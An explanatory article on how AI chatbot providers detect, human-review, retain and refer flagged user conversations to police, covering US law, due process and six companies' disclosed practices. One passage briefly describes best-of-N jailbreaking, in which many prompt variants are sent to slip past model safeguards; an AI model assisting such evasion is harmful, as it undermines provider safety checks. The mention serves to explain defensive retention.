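# Who sees flagged AI conversations and what due process users are owed

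## Flagged conversations and the meaning of due process

Companies that run AI chatbots, called providers here, scan what users write for signs of abuse or danger. A flag marks a conversation or account as a possible violation or danger, and it can come from an automated system or another person's report. A flag can lead the provider's staff to read the conversation, and the provider may then warn the user, close the account or tell the police. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and officers arrested her on a written-threats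 charge. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses these two cases to illustrate the dilemma that a provider may fail to prevent violence if it stays silent, but may subject someone who made no preparations to act on their threatening words to an investigation if it reports them.

Ruth, an invented user, runs the stockroom of a furniture store. One night, after her supervisor has cut her hours again, she tells a chatbot that she could kill him, that she means it, and that she knows when he locks up alone. Two messages later she asks for help with a letter of complaint. The provider now holds her messages, the model's replies, the times they were sent, and the account they belong to.

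A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, gives Ruth's message a high score for violent threats, and the system stores the score and flags the conversation. If the conversation then goes to human review, in which an employee reads it and decides what to do, the employee will probably leave a note of the decision. A warning or a ban adds an entry to Ruth's account history. After a ban, OpenAI may also close a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A report to the police can include all or part of the conversation along with Ruth's account details, and the police will keep their own file, which the provider cannot take back.

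Cheon and colleagues divide this path into conversation, detection, review, referral and later use, and ask at each stage what has changed since the user typed. Ruth wrote to get an answer. Detection uses her words to assess risk, and review shows them to a stranger. After referral, the purpose can shift again, from preventing harm to punishing her. Each step may look small, but comparing each stage with the original conversation shows how much has changed in total. Cheon and colleagues also hold that a referral made to prevent harm does not by itself justify using the same conversation to convict.

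### How automated flagging works

OpenAI says its detection tools are classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems". The general techniques are well known, regardless of how a given product implements them.

Developers train a classifier on messages that people have labeled, for instance as threats or harmless talk, so that it can score new messages, commonly between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely a message resembles the labeled threats, not what Ruth intends. Someone at the company picks a cutoff, and the system flags every message that scores at or above it. A lower cutoff catches more people who mean their threats, but it also produces more false positives, which are flagged people who neither did nor were going to do what the system is meant to find. A higher cutoff reduces both. Because few users plan violence, false positives can outnumber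 real cases even when the classifier is good.

A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. A provider can give it the written policy and a conversation and have it judge whether the conversation breaks the policy. It can take context into account, such as Ruth's letter of complaint or the fact that a threat comes from a character in a novel. Because it needs more computing power than a small classifier, it suits a second review of conversations that a smaller tool has already flagged.

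Hash-matching is mainly for images. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and the system compares it with a list of hashes of images that investigators have already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Changing one pixel changes the whole string in a cryptographic hash, while a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A match is good evidence that the file is a known image or a close copy. An image that a model has just generated is not on the list, and the method is no use on Ruth's message.

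Blocklists are simpler still. They are lists of words, links or accounts that trigger a flag whenever they appear. They are fast but don't account for meaning. A list containing the word "kill" would flag Ruth, and also a programmer asking how to kill a frozen process.

What the tools search for depends on the provider's rules. OpenAI's rules cover threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, the destruction of property and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things. The company also writes that some risks only become clear over a long conversation or across several, so a flag may rest on a pattern rather than a single sentence the user could point to. A flag can also begin with a person's report. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a channel through which users and outsiders can report violations.

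### Three routes to the state

Ruth's conversation could reach the government if the provider volunteers it or the authorities demand it. Providers also have a legal duty to report CSAM, which her conversation does not contain. American law sets a different test for each route.

A referral is a report that no authority asked for. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs referrals. Under section 2702, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), companies that offer the public electronic communication or remote computing services may not knowingly disclose the contents of their customers' communications. The most important exception for threats is the emergency exception, § 2702(b)(8). It says a provider may give contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires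 disclosure without delay. A parallel clause covers account records.

This wording gives the provider wide discretion. It permits disclosure without requiring it, and although the provider's belief must be honest, the text does not say it must also be reasonable. In 2001 Congress allowed disclosure where the provider "reasonably believes" that there is "immediate danger", but in 2002 it replaced that language with the present test. Another exception covers contents that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, though a company that scans conversations on purpose would have trouble arguing that it obtained them inadvertently.

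The emergency exception also applies when the police make an urgent request. This is not a referral, because the police start the exchange, but the provider can still refuse. Outside checks on the exception are limited. Each year the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts had their contents disclosed to the Justice Department under the exception, and summarize the basis for disclosure in cases that closed without criminal charges. That count does not include reports to state and local police, the most likely recipients in a case like Ruth's.

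Providers have no such discretion over CSAM. *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, requires a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent violation to report it as soon as reasonably possible, whether or not there is an emergency. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that passes them on to law enforcement. According to the amendment notes in the current U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, Congress extended the duty in 2024 to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and required providers to preserve what they reported for a year instead of 90 days. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and willful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users.

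Subsection (f) of the same statute does not require providers to monitor users or scan for the material, but a provider that scans and learns of such material must report it. The disclaimer also has a constitutional function, because if Congress required scanning, a court could treat the provider as an agent of the government and subject it to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

When authorities compel disclosure under section 2703, what they must show depends on the information they want. A subpoena, which needs no judge's prior approval, is enough for a user's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment. Other non-content records generally require at least a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" showing their relevance to an ongoing criminal investigation. Authorities usually need a warrant for contents. The statute still lets them use a subpoena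 or a court order, with notice to the customer, for some older or remotely stored contents, but Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that technology companies have routinely required a warrant since the court decision in *Warshak*.

A warrant can compel an AI company to disclose user information even if no conversation was flagged. In September 2025, federal investigators were looking for a child exploitation suspect whom they knew only by a username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) recounts that prosecutors obtained a warrant that described the account by that prompt and required OpenAI to identify its owner.

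All of this assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues that it does, because courts have for more than twenty years treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it. By that reasoning, prompts and replies are both "contents". Panelists at a discussion summarized by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought the act likely covered many chatbots. There is some doubt, because the act's protection for remote computing extends only to contents that a provider holds solely for storage or processing and may not access for other purposes. A company whose terms allow it to train models on chats might fall outside that part of the law. If the act did not apply at all, neither would its ban on voluntary disclosure, and a provider could hand over Ruth's conversation without any emergency, subject to its own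 promises and other law.

When police seek a warrant, they already suspect someone, and a judge checks their grounds before issuing it. Cheon and colleagues point out that in a referral, the company finds the conversation by its own criteria and is the first to decide whether it meets the legal test. No one outside the company has to review that decision before the police receive Ruth's words.

### What due process requires

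Due process is fair procedure before or after a decision that harms someone. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth places the same limit on the states. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* summarizes the general requirement as notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal. Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil* quotes the further requirement that the hearing come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". For Ruth's closed account, this would mean telling her what the provider did and why, in enough detail for her to answer, and then having someone other than the original reviewer consider her reply.

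Courts do not demand the same procedure everywhere. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold an evidentiary hearing before it stopped a man's Social Security disability payments. It held that the government did not, and told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
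- the government's interest, including the fiscal and administrative burden of more procedure.

According to the Social Security Administration's summary of the ruling in Eldridge's case, the burden of giving every claimant a prior hearing on demand outweighed the benefit.

The test weighs the harm a safeguard prevents against the burden it imposes. Suppose a safeguard, such as a second reader, lowers the chance of a wrong decision by Δ*p*, a wrong decision does the person harm *L*, and the safeguard imposes a burden *C* per case. The factors roughly favor the safeguard when Δ*p* × *L* > *C*. The Court gave no such formula, and nobody has a good measure of the harm done by a night visit from armed officers. Still, a high error rate alone does not justify a safeguard, which must also remove some of the errors. A police referral could call for more care than an account warning because a mistaken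 referral can do more harm. On the separate question of timing, Eldridge lost his claim to a hearing *before* the payments stopped, and a hearing afterward can be the only practical kind when advance notice would defeat the purpose of acting.

### Why the Constitution does not bind the provider

None of this gives Ruth a constitutional claim against the company. Under the state action doctrine, the Fourteenth Amendment restricts only government action, as a Heritage Foundation essay explains. The law article *State Action Doctrine* finds only one exception in the Constitution, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery. Its reasoning is that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, which can then regulate private conduct by statute.

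Ruth's position is close to that of Catherine Jackson, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974). Jackson sued a privately owned utility, alleging that it had cut off her electricity without first giving her notice, a hearing or a chance to pay. The company held a certificate from the Pennsylvania utility commission, but according to Jurman (1976) in *Constitutional Law*, the Court found the state's connection with the cutoff too weak to make it the state's own act. A banned chatbot user would have a weaker case than Jackson, because a chatbot is less essential than electricity and the state regulates the company providing it less closely.

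The doctrine remains settled law, but it has critics. The Freedom Forum's *'Congress Shall Make No Law'* quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who asked in 1985 why society should tolerate violations of speech, privacy and equality just because a private entity commits them.

Constitutional limits apply again once the police act. Officers need lawful grounds to arrest Ruth, and if prosecutors charge her, she has the rights of any defendant. But by then the referral has already happened, and those rights don't apply to the closure of her account. Whether the Fourth Amendment protects the chat log itself is less clear. Under an older rule, people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to third parties. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had applied or rejected that rule for chatbot histories. The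 Supreme Court has since decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone location data. In a commentary published by Best Lawyers, a lawyer interprets the decision as rejecting the idea that people waive their privacy by giving a company data to use its service. On that interpretation, the Court's reasoning extends to prompts even though its holding does not.

Any procedure a provider owes its users must therefore come from statute, contract or ethics. Legislatures can require notice and appeal. A contract, meaning the terms of use and any published policy a court would enforce with them, can give a user very little. OpenAI writes that it "may notify" users of an action with reasons, that they can appeal by email, and that it "may reassess". It firmly promises only to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Cheon and colleagues reviewed 27 public documents from six American AI companies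 and found that none of the companies disclosed whether it notifies users after a referral. They argue on ethical grounds that the provider bears the burden of justification, whatever it has promised, because it sends a private conversation somewhere new and knows the standards it used to detect that conversation.

People who accept that providers owe users something still disagree about what. Some want providers to report dangerous users sooner, on weaker signs than they now require. Others would treat conversations more like a therapist's, keeping them confidential unless there is a serious threat to someone's life or safety. People also disagree about whether each user should get notice, reasons and an appeal, or whether outside oversight of the whole system would correct more errors than individual complaints. The answers depend heavily on how often flags are wrong, how a flag affects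 the user, and whether reporting prevents violence.

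## Who sees a flagged conversation at the AI company

If Ruth had written to ChatGPT, her flagged message would have entered a review process that OpenAI described in April 2026. Of the six companies Cheon and colleagues studied, only OpenAI had disclosed both the steps from detection to referral and its standard for referring a conversation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, reserve broad rights to share conversations but reveal much less about who reads them and who decides whether to share them.

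### OpenAI's review process

After automated tools flag a conversation, a trained reviewer assesses it. According to OpenAI, reviewers consider what the user wrote, the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". Ruth's reviewer would probably see her request for help with a letter of complaint, which makes the threat look more like anger than a plan. The reviewer might also read what she wrote in other weeks about her health or her marriage. Having this context makes a mistake less likely, but it requires a stranger to read more about Ruth's private life. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information, has them work in secure systems and holds them to confidentiality requirements.

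The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find that Ruth broke the rules, or pass it on for closer review. If she committed an offense that calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off her access immediately. Most cases end with this reviewer, including most that lead to bans for violence.

Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply when they see "indicators of potentially serious, real-world harm". They rate the overall risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

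Reviewers ban a user for what the user did on the service, but they refer a user because of what they think may happen outside it. They could ban Ruth for the threat and still conclude that she is no danger to her supervisor. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Cheon and colleagues report that OpenAI suspended the account after detection and human review, but made no referral because it had found no credible and imminent plan. Better detection would not have changed that outcome, since people at the company had already seen the conversations.

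OpenAI has changed how it describes the decision to report users to the police. In August 2025, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, its wording was "we notify law enforcement" when the risk is imminent and credible. It added that its criteria are flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to ChatGPT. The newer wording commits OpenAI more firmly to reporting and lets reviewers infer a danger that the user has not spelled out.

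### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria. Such criteria are usually a fixed set of questions that reviewers answer in every case, so that two people who read the same conversation are more likely to agree. For Ruth, the questions might cover whether she has a target, a weapon, a time and a history of violence, and what she did after making the threat. She has a target and knows when he is alone, but she has mentioned no weapon, and two messages after the threat she wanted to write a letter. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether its criteria give most weight to stated intent, which would rank her as dangerous, or to preparation, which would not.

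Companies have a reason to keep some of this secret, since a person who knows what triggers a flag can avoid it, but that reason is stronger for detection than for referral. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish the facts that decide a referral, but not the detection algorithm. Someone planning an attack can already hide it from a monitored chatbot by not mentioning it.

The size of the review staff is also unknown. In August 2025 OpenAI referred to "a small team" without giving a number, and it has not published how many cases each reviewer handles. Its test for referring a threat to others is whether the harm is imminent, but it sets no public time limit for the review, so a correct decision may come too late to help the person under threat.

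It is unclear whether a person reads every flagged conversation. In its April account, OpenAI wrote that trained personnel assess a conversation when its systems flag it. A week later, its page about content moderation said only that its team "may review flagged content". The first statement seems to cover every case, but under the second, some decisions could be automated. A user challenging a ban would need to know which statement applied.

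In 2025, Al-Sibai asked in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* how OpenAI works out where a user is, and how it guards against someone impersonating another person and typing threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared, and it addressed neither question in its April 2026 account. Both questions matter for referrals because a reviewer can judge a conversation correctly and still send police to the wrong home.

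OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). That report would need to state how many flagged conversations people read, how many they escalated and how long each step took for readers to understand the process.

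### What the other five companies disclose

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) names a Safeguards Team, which designs and runs the detection systems and also handles appeals. Anthropic's privacy policy, as Cheon and colleagues quote it, allows the company to share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. In its consumer terms, the company reserves the right to report users to the police "at our sole discretion", but it does not identify who exercises that discretion.

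Most of what is known about Anthropic's process in practice comes from the police. According to the arrest report in the Florida case, which Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a human review team read the flagged messages because they were so severe, and the company then contacted the police. This is close to the sequence OpenAI has published. In another case, a Claude user named Anthropic's chief executive as a target on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, and the company notified the San Francisco police more than three days later, at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. It is not public whether that time was spent on detection, waiting for a reviewer or making the decision. An Anthropic spokesperson described the case as the safeguards process "working as intended".

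Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for establishing what the company may do but not who does it, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers decide not to report. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case.

Many accounts may be banned without anyone reading the user's conversation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each ban for just two minutes would take roughly 380 full-time employees. Some bans, such as those for opening an account in an unsupported country, don't require reading a conversation. Anthropic does not publish how many of the rest a person approved.

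Google is more open about who reads conversations than about who decides to share them outside the company. It discloses in its Gemini apps privacy notice that human reviewers, including trained reviewers from its service providers, look at some of the data it collects. The listed purposes include providing, improving and protecting its services. Its general privacy policy permits sharing personal information "outside of Google" if it believes in good faith that this is needed to protect someone's rights, property or safety. Cheon and colleagues found nothing connecting the reviewers to the decision to share.

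Microsoft mentions automated and human review in its terms for Copilot, its chatbot, but sets no conditions there for reporting a user. It says on a company-wide page about government requests that it sometimes gives police limited information to prevent an emergency involving death or serious physical injury, and that it may also report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. Cheon and colleagues apply that page to Copilot, but acknowledge that one could read it as excluding the chatbot.

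Meta tells users in its AI terms that review of their conversations "may be automated or manual (human)". In its general terms, it says that it has dedicated teams around the world and may contact law enforcement "based on our assessment", but it doesn't identify who makes the assessment. xAI allows "authorized personnel" to review conversations for business purposes that include investigating misuse. It may disclose personal information to "others" to protect any person's safety. X's separate policies apply to people who use Grok inside the social network X.

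People may make the companies' referral decisions even where the companies do not say so. In the Florida case, people at Anthropic read the messages before the referral, although its policies do not promise this. Without such a promise, the company could end the practice without telling anyone, and a user reported without human review would have no commitment to point to.

*AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, looks at the same chain of decisions at a different set of companies. The paper, published in November 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, examines what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu state on their websites, according to Brinsa. It probably starts from the argument in their earlier work, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their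 Users?* (2026), that AI systems are opaque and that accountability for them is spread among executives and system designers. The same difficulty arises with a referral. If a classifier flags Ruth, one reviewer escalates her case and another calls the police, each reviewer can treat the real decision as someone else's.

The table below compares the six companies. "Not stated" means that Cheon and colleagues found no such statement in the documents they collected.

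| Company | Who may read a chat | Who decides on a referral | Whom the company may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained reviewers | Human reviewers, using unpublished criteria | Police, for risks to others; parents of linked teenagers; an adult's trusted contact; "industry peers" |
| Anthropic | A human review team, according to an arrest report | Not stated; the company reserves "sole discretion" | Police, governments and other third parties; business customers, through warnings on their accounts |
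| Google | Human reviewers, some of them from service providers | Not stated | Unnamed parties "outside of Google" |
| Microsoft | Human reviewers, with no further description | Not stated | Police |
| Meta | Human reviewers, with no further description | Not stated | Police, governments, other Meta companies and "industry peers"; parents of teenagers |
| xAI | "Authorized personnel" | Not stated | Unnamed "others" |

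The privacy policies of OpenAI and Meta both mention "industry peers." OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with them, including information about a person's use of its services, if it decides in its sole discretion that the person broke its terms. A ban at one company could therefore lead to a ban at another. This sharing could help stop people who switch chatbots after each ban, but it could also spread a mistaken flag to companies that never saw the original conversation.

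### Employees and contractors

Of the six companies, only Google states plainly in its quoted policies that some reviewers work for outside firms. OpenAI refers to "trained personnel" and "our team", and xAI refers to "authorized personnel". These phrases could all include contractors as well as employees.

Contractors do read ChatGPT conversations for another purpose, which is to improve OpenAI's models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported this in September 2026, using leaked internal documents and real prompts, and said the chats could include sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors were reportedly doing this work (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI anonymizes the conversations but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors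 Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*).

Anonymizing a conversation is hard because users identify themselves in what they write. Even if OpenAI removed Ruth's name and email address, her messages might still contain her supervisor's name, the store where they work and the time he locks up. A contractor who lived in the same town could recognize both of them.

Project Lily shows that a person may read a conversation even if it does not look dangerous. But the project concerns model evaluation, so it does not establish that contractors handle safety flags. The people who review flags, whether employees or contractors, may see more identifying information than the Lily contractors do. They have to connect conversations to an account to examine a user's behavior over time, and a referral is of little use to the police unless it helps them find someone.

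Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled people about their privacy, because "strangers" at third-party companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. These claims are so far only allegations. According to Constantin, Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects users' data must inform them. Under that ruling, OpenAI could not leave this duty to a contractor.

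### Business customers

Many people use a provider's model through another business's product, without having an account with the provider. The product sends messages to the model and receives replies through an application programming interface (API). If Ruth had typed her threat into a journaling app that runs on Claude, she would be the app company's user, and the app company would be Anthropic's customer.

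Anthropic warns individual users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For API customers, it bases warnings on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". The journaling company would get a warning about a pattern among all its users, so Ruth's one message would probably not be enough to cause one. In its public explanation, Anthropic does not give the thresholds or say whether a warning identifies the messages behind it. A warning that identifies them would let the journaling company, as well as Anthropic, learn what Ruth wrote. Otherwise, the journaling company may have to search its own records for the messages, and its employees could end up reading the diaries of people whom no system had flagged.

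A flag on an organization can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic sometimes pauses an organization because of unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing see a notice of the hold when they log in. They can ask the Safeguards team to review it again. Someone using an outside company's app doesn't get this notice and would depend on that company to pass on any warning or contest it.

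### Parents and trusted contacts

Providers handle signs of self-harm differently from threats to others, mostly by notifying family and friends. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI sends the notice by email, text message, push notification or all three, and includes only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety.

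Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026. According to its announcement, quoted by Cheon and colleagues, Meta built a dedicated AI system to find conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to self-harm, even subtly. A person checks every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta promises this check while it continues to improve its detection, so the check may not be permanent. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta says it will "err on the side of caution and alert the parent". That choice will catch more teenagers in danger, but it will also produce more alerts about song lyrics, dark jokes and questions asked on behalf of a friend. It also relies on the parent being a safe person to tell.

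Adults can choose for themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer a feature that lets an adult name one other adult whom the company may alert about a risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names a contact, who has one week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
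3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in. It includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

Either the user or the trusted contact can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through. Its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also warns users that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be able to respond right away. The contact gives up some privacy too, since OpenAI may receive their name, email address or phone number even if they have never used its products.

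A user with a trusted contact knows in advance who might receive an alert, learns during the conversation that one is possible, and can rely on a human check and a limit on what the message contains. OpenAI's only comparable public promise about police referrals is the human check, although a mistaken referral can do much more damage than a mistaken text to a friend. Some of the difference is justified, because a warning could lead a person planning an attack to act sooner or hide the evidence, and police may need details that a friend does not. Neither reason explains the lack of a published target for review time. Cheon and colleagues similarly take the alerts at OpenAI and Meta as proof that companies can be this specific when they choose to be.

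### Self-harm and the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy. That still appears to be its position. In April 2026 it described police referrals only for risks to others, and for self-harm it pointed to crisis resources, parents and the planned trusted contact. Cheon and colleagues treated the 2025 statement as still in effect in October 2026 because the April account had not changed it.

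But this is an inference from silence, and the word "currently" limited the statement to practice at the time. OpenAI could start referring self-harm cases without breaking any published promise. Its privacy policy of September 2026 still allows it to share data with governments to protect the safety of users. The emergency exception would not prevent referrals either, since the person in danger can be the user.

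The other five companies do not make even that limited statement in the documents that Cheon and colleagues collected. Anthropic says Claude should direct people with suicidal thoughts to helplines, mental health professionals, friends or family, but does not state whether it might send such a conversation to the police. Google lists suicide prevention among the emergencies in which it may give information to a government agency, but under a heading about requests from the authorities. People who tell one of these chatbots that they want to die cannot learn from the company's policies whether the police might be sent to them.

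## How long flagged conversations are kept and who can demand them

Suppose Ruth deletes a conversation she regrets. If no system flagged it, the provider will probably erase it within about a month. The provider can keep a flagged conversation for years, and in that time the police or the other side in a lawsuit may be able to get it.

### Ordinary, deleted and flagged chats

ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it must keep the chat longer for "security or legal obligations". Temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, can stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI gives no separate period there for flagged chats, so Ruth could not work out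 when hers would be permanently deleted.

Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days, except those its automated systems flag as breaking its rules. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, it keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for business customers.

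The longer period starts with the automated flag, even if no person has confirmed it, and Anthropic lists no shorter period for a flag that a reviewer later dismisses. The score can also be kept five years longer than the text. Someone looking at Ruth's record in year six might see her high score for violent threats, but could not see that she went on to ask for help with a letter of complaint.

Google keeps a chat that a human reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It deletes other chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to three months, 36 months or never. If they turn off the setting that saves their activity, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Google says that deleting the account's history doesn't remove reviewed chats because it disconnects them from the account before sending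 them to outside reviewers. Reviewers also read chats to improve the product, so harmless conversations can be kept for up to three years too.

Businesses that build on a model through an API have different terms. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can include prompts, replies and classifier results, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. Google keeps everything sent through the Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* document. On its separate cloud platform, Google may keep logs of suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers that have signed a master agreement.

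Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, Azure. It does not store prompts for automated review, but it may store flagged ones for employees to read, and it does not state how long it keeps them. An earlier version of its page gave a limit of 30 days. In a forum thread, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a customer asked about the missing figure, and a Microsoft employee replied that the limit still applied. A forum reply is a weak basis for a customer that has to tell its own users how long their prompts may be kept.

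King and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Cheon and colleagues, found that privacy policies often omit key information about how long companies keep conversations and whether they train models on them.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Flagged or human-reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No period stated |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
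| Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | Up to 3 years after human review |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm; no limit stated |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period stated |
| Google Cloud, standard Google models | No logging for abuse unless flagged | Up to 90 days |
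| Microsoft Azure | No storage for automated review | Possible storage for human review; no period stated |

### Why providers keep flagged conversations

Some abuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Microsoft likewise looks at how often a customer's prompts trigger its filters and how severe they are, and treats repeated attempts as a sign of intent.

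A history could help Ruth, because a reviewer who saw no earlier threats would have more reason to think she was just angry. It could also hurt her if a classifier had misread a crime story she wrote last spring, because the new flag would then look like part of a pattern. The argument also doesn't justify a two-year limit. Anthropic searches 30 days of traffic on its most capable models for patterns of misuse, though it keeps flagged material longer.

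Companies also keep records for their own investigations and other people's. In 2024 Google told Gemini API customers that it would use its logs solely to detect abuse and "for required legal or regulatory disclosures". Willison (2024) wrote on his blog that this sounded as if somebody could subpoena the logged requests. The main privacy objection to long retention for any purpose is that others can demand, for their own reasons, records that a company collected to enforce its rules.

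Appeals are a better reason for keeping flagged chats, at least from the user's side. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats "to resolve disputes", and without the text nobody could show that a classifier had flagged a chat wrongly. The user needs to see the text too. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. Appeals also justify keeping the text only until the appeal is over.

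The last use is training the detectors. One version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations, whereas training on other conversations generally requires the user's permission. Wrongly flagged messages are useful for this because a classifier trained on corrected mistakes should make fewer of them. The objection is that if Ruth has refused to let the company train on her chats, even a mistaken flag would override her refusal for what may be the most private conversation in her account.

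### Zero data retention

Approved business customers can avoid most of this through a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep prompts or replies once it has processed a request. Providers do not offer these agreements to individuals using a chatbot. Classifiers still scan each request, but employees normally have no stored conversation to read later.

OpenAI also offers a weaker version called Modified Abuse Monitoring. It keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs, but some product features can still store conversations in order to function. Under either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

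OpenAI makes exceptions to zero retention. It scans uploaded images for CSAM and keeps suspected images for manual review, regardless of the contract. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with advance written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep that customer's flagged content and have people read it. Under a milder version of this measure, OpenAI stores the content encrypted and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

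When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it required 30 days' retention of conversations from every business that used them, including those with zero retention agreements for older models, because it needed to look for patterns across many requests. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

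Many customers objected, especially banks, hospitals and law firms, whose own rules limit who may hold their data. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the policy led companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

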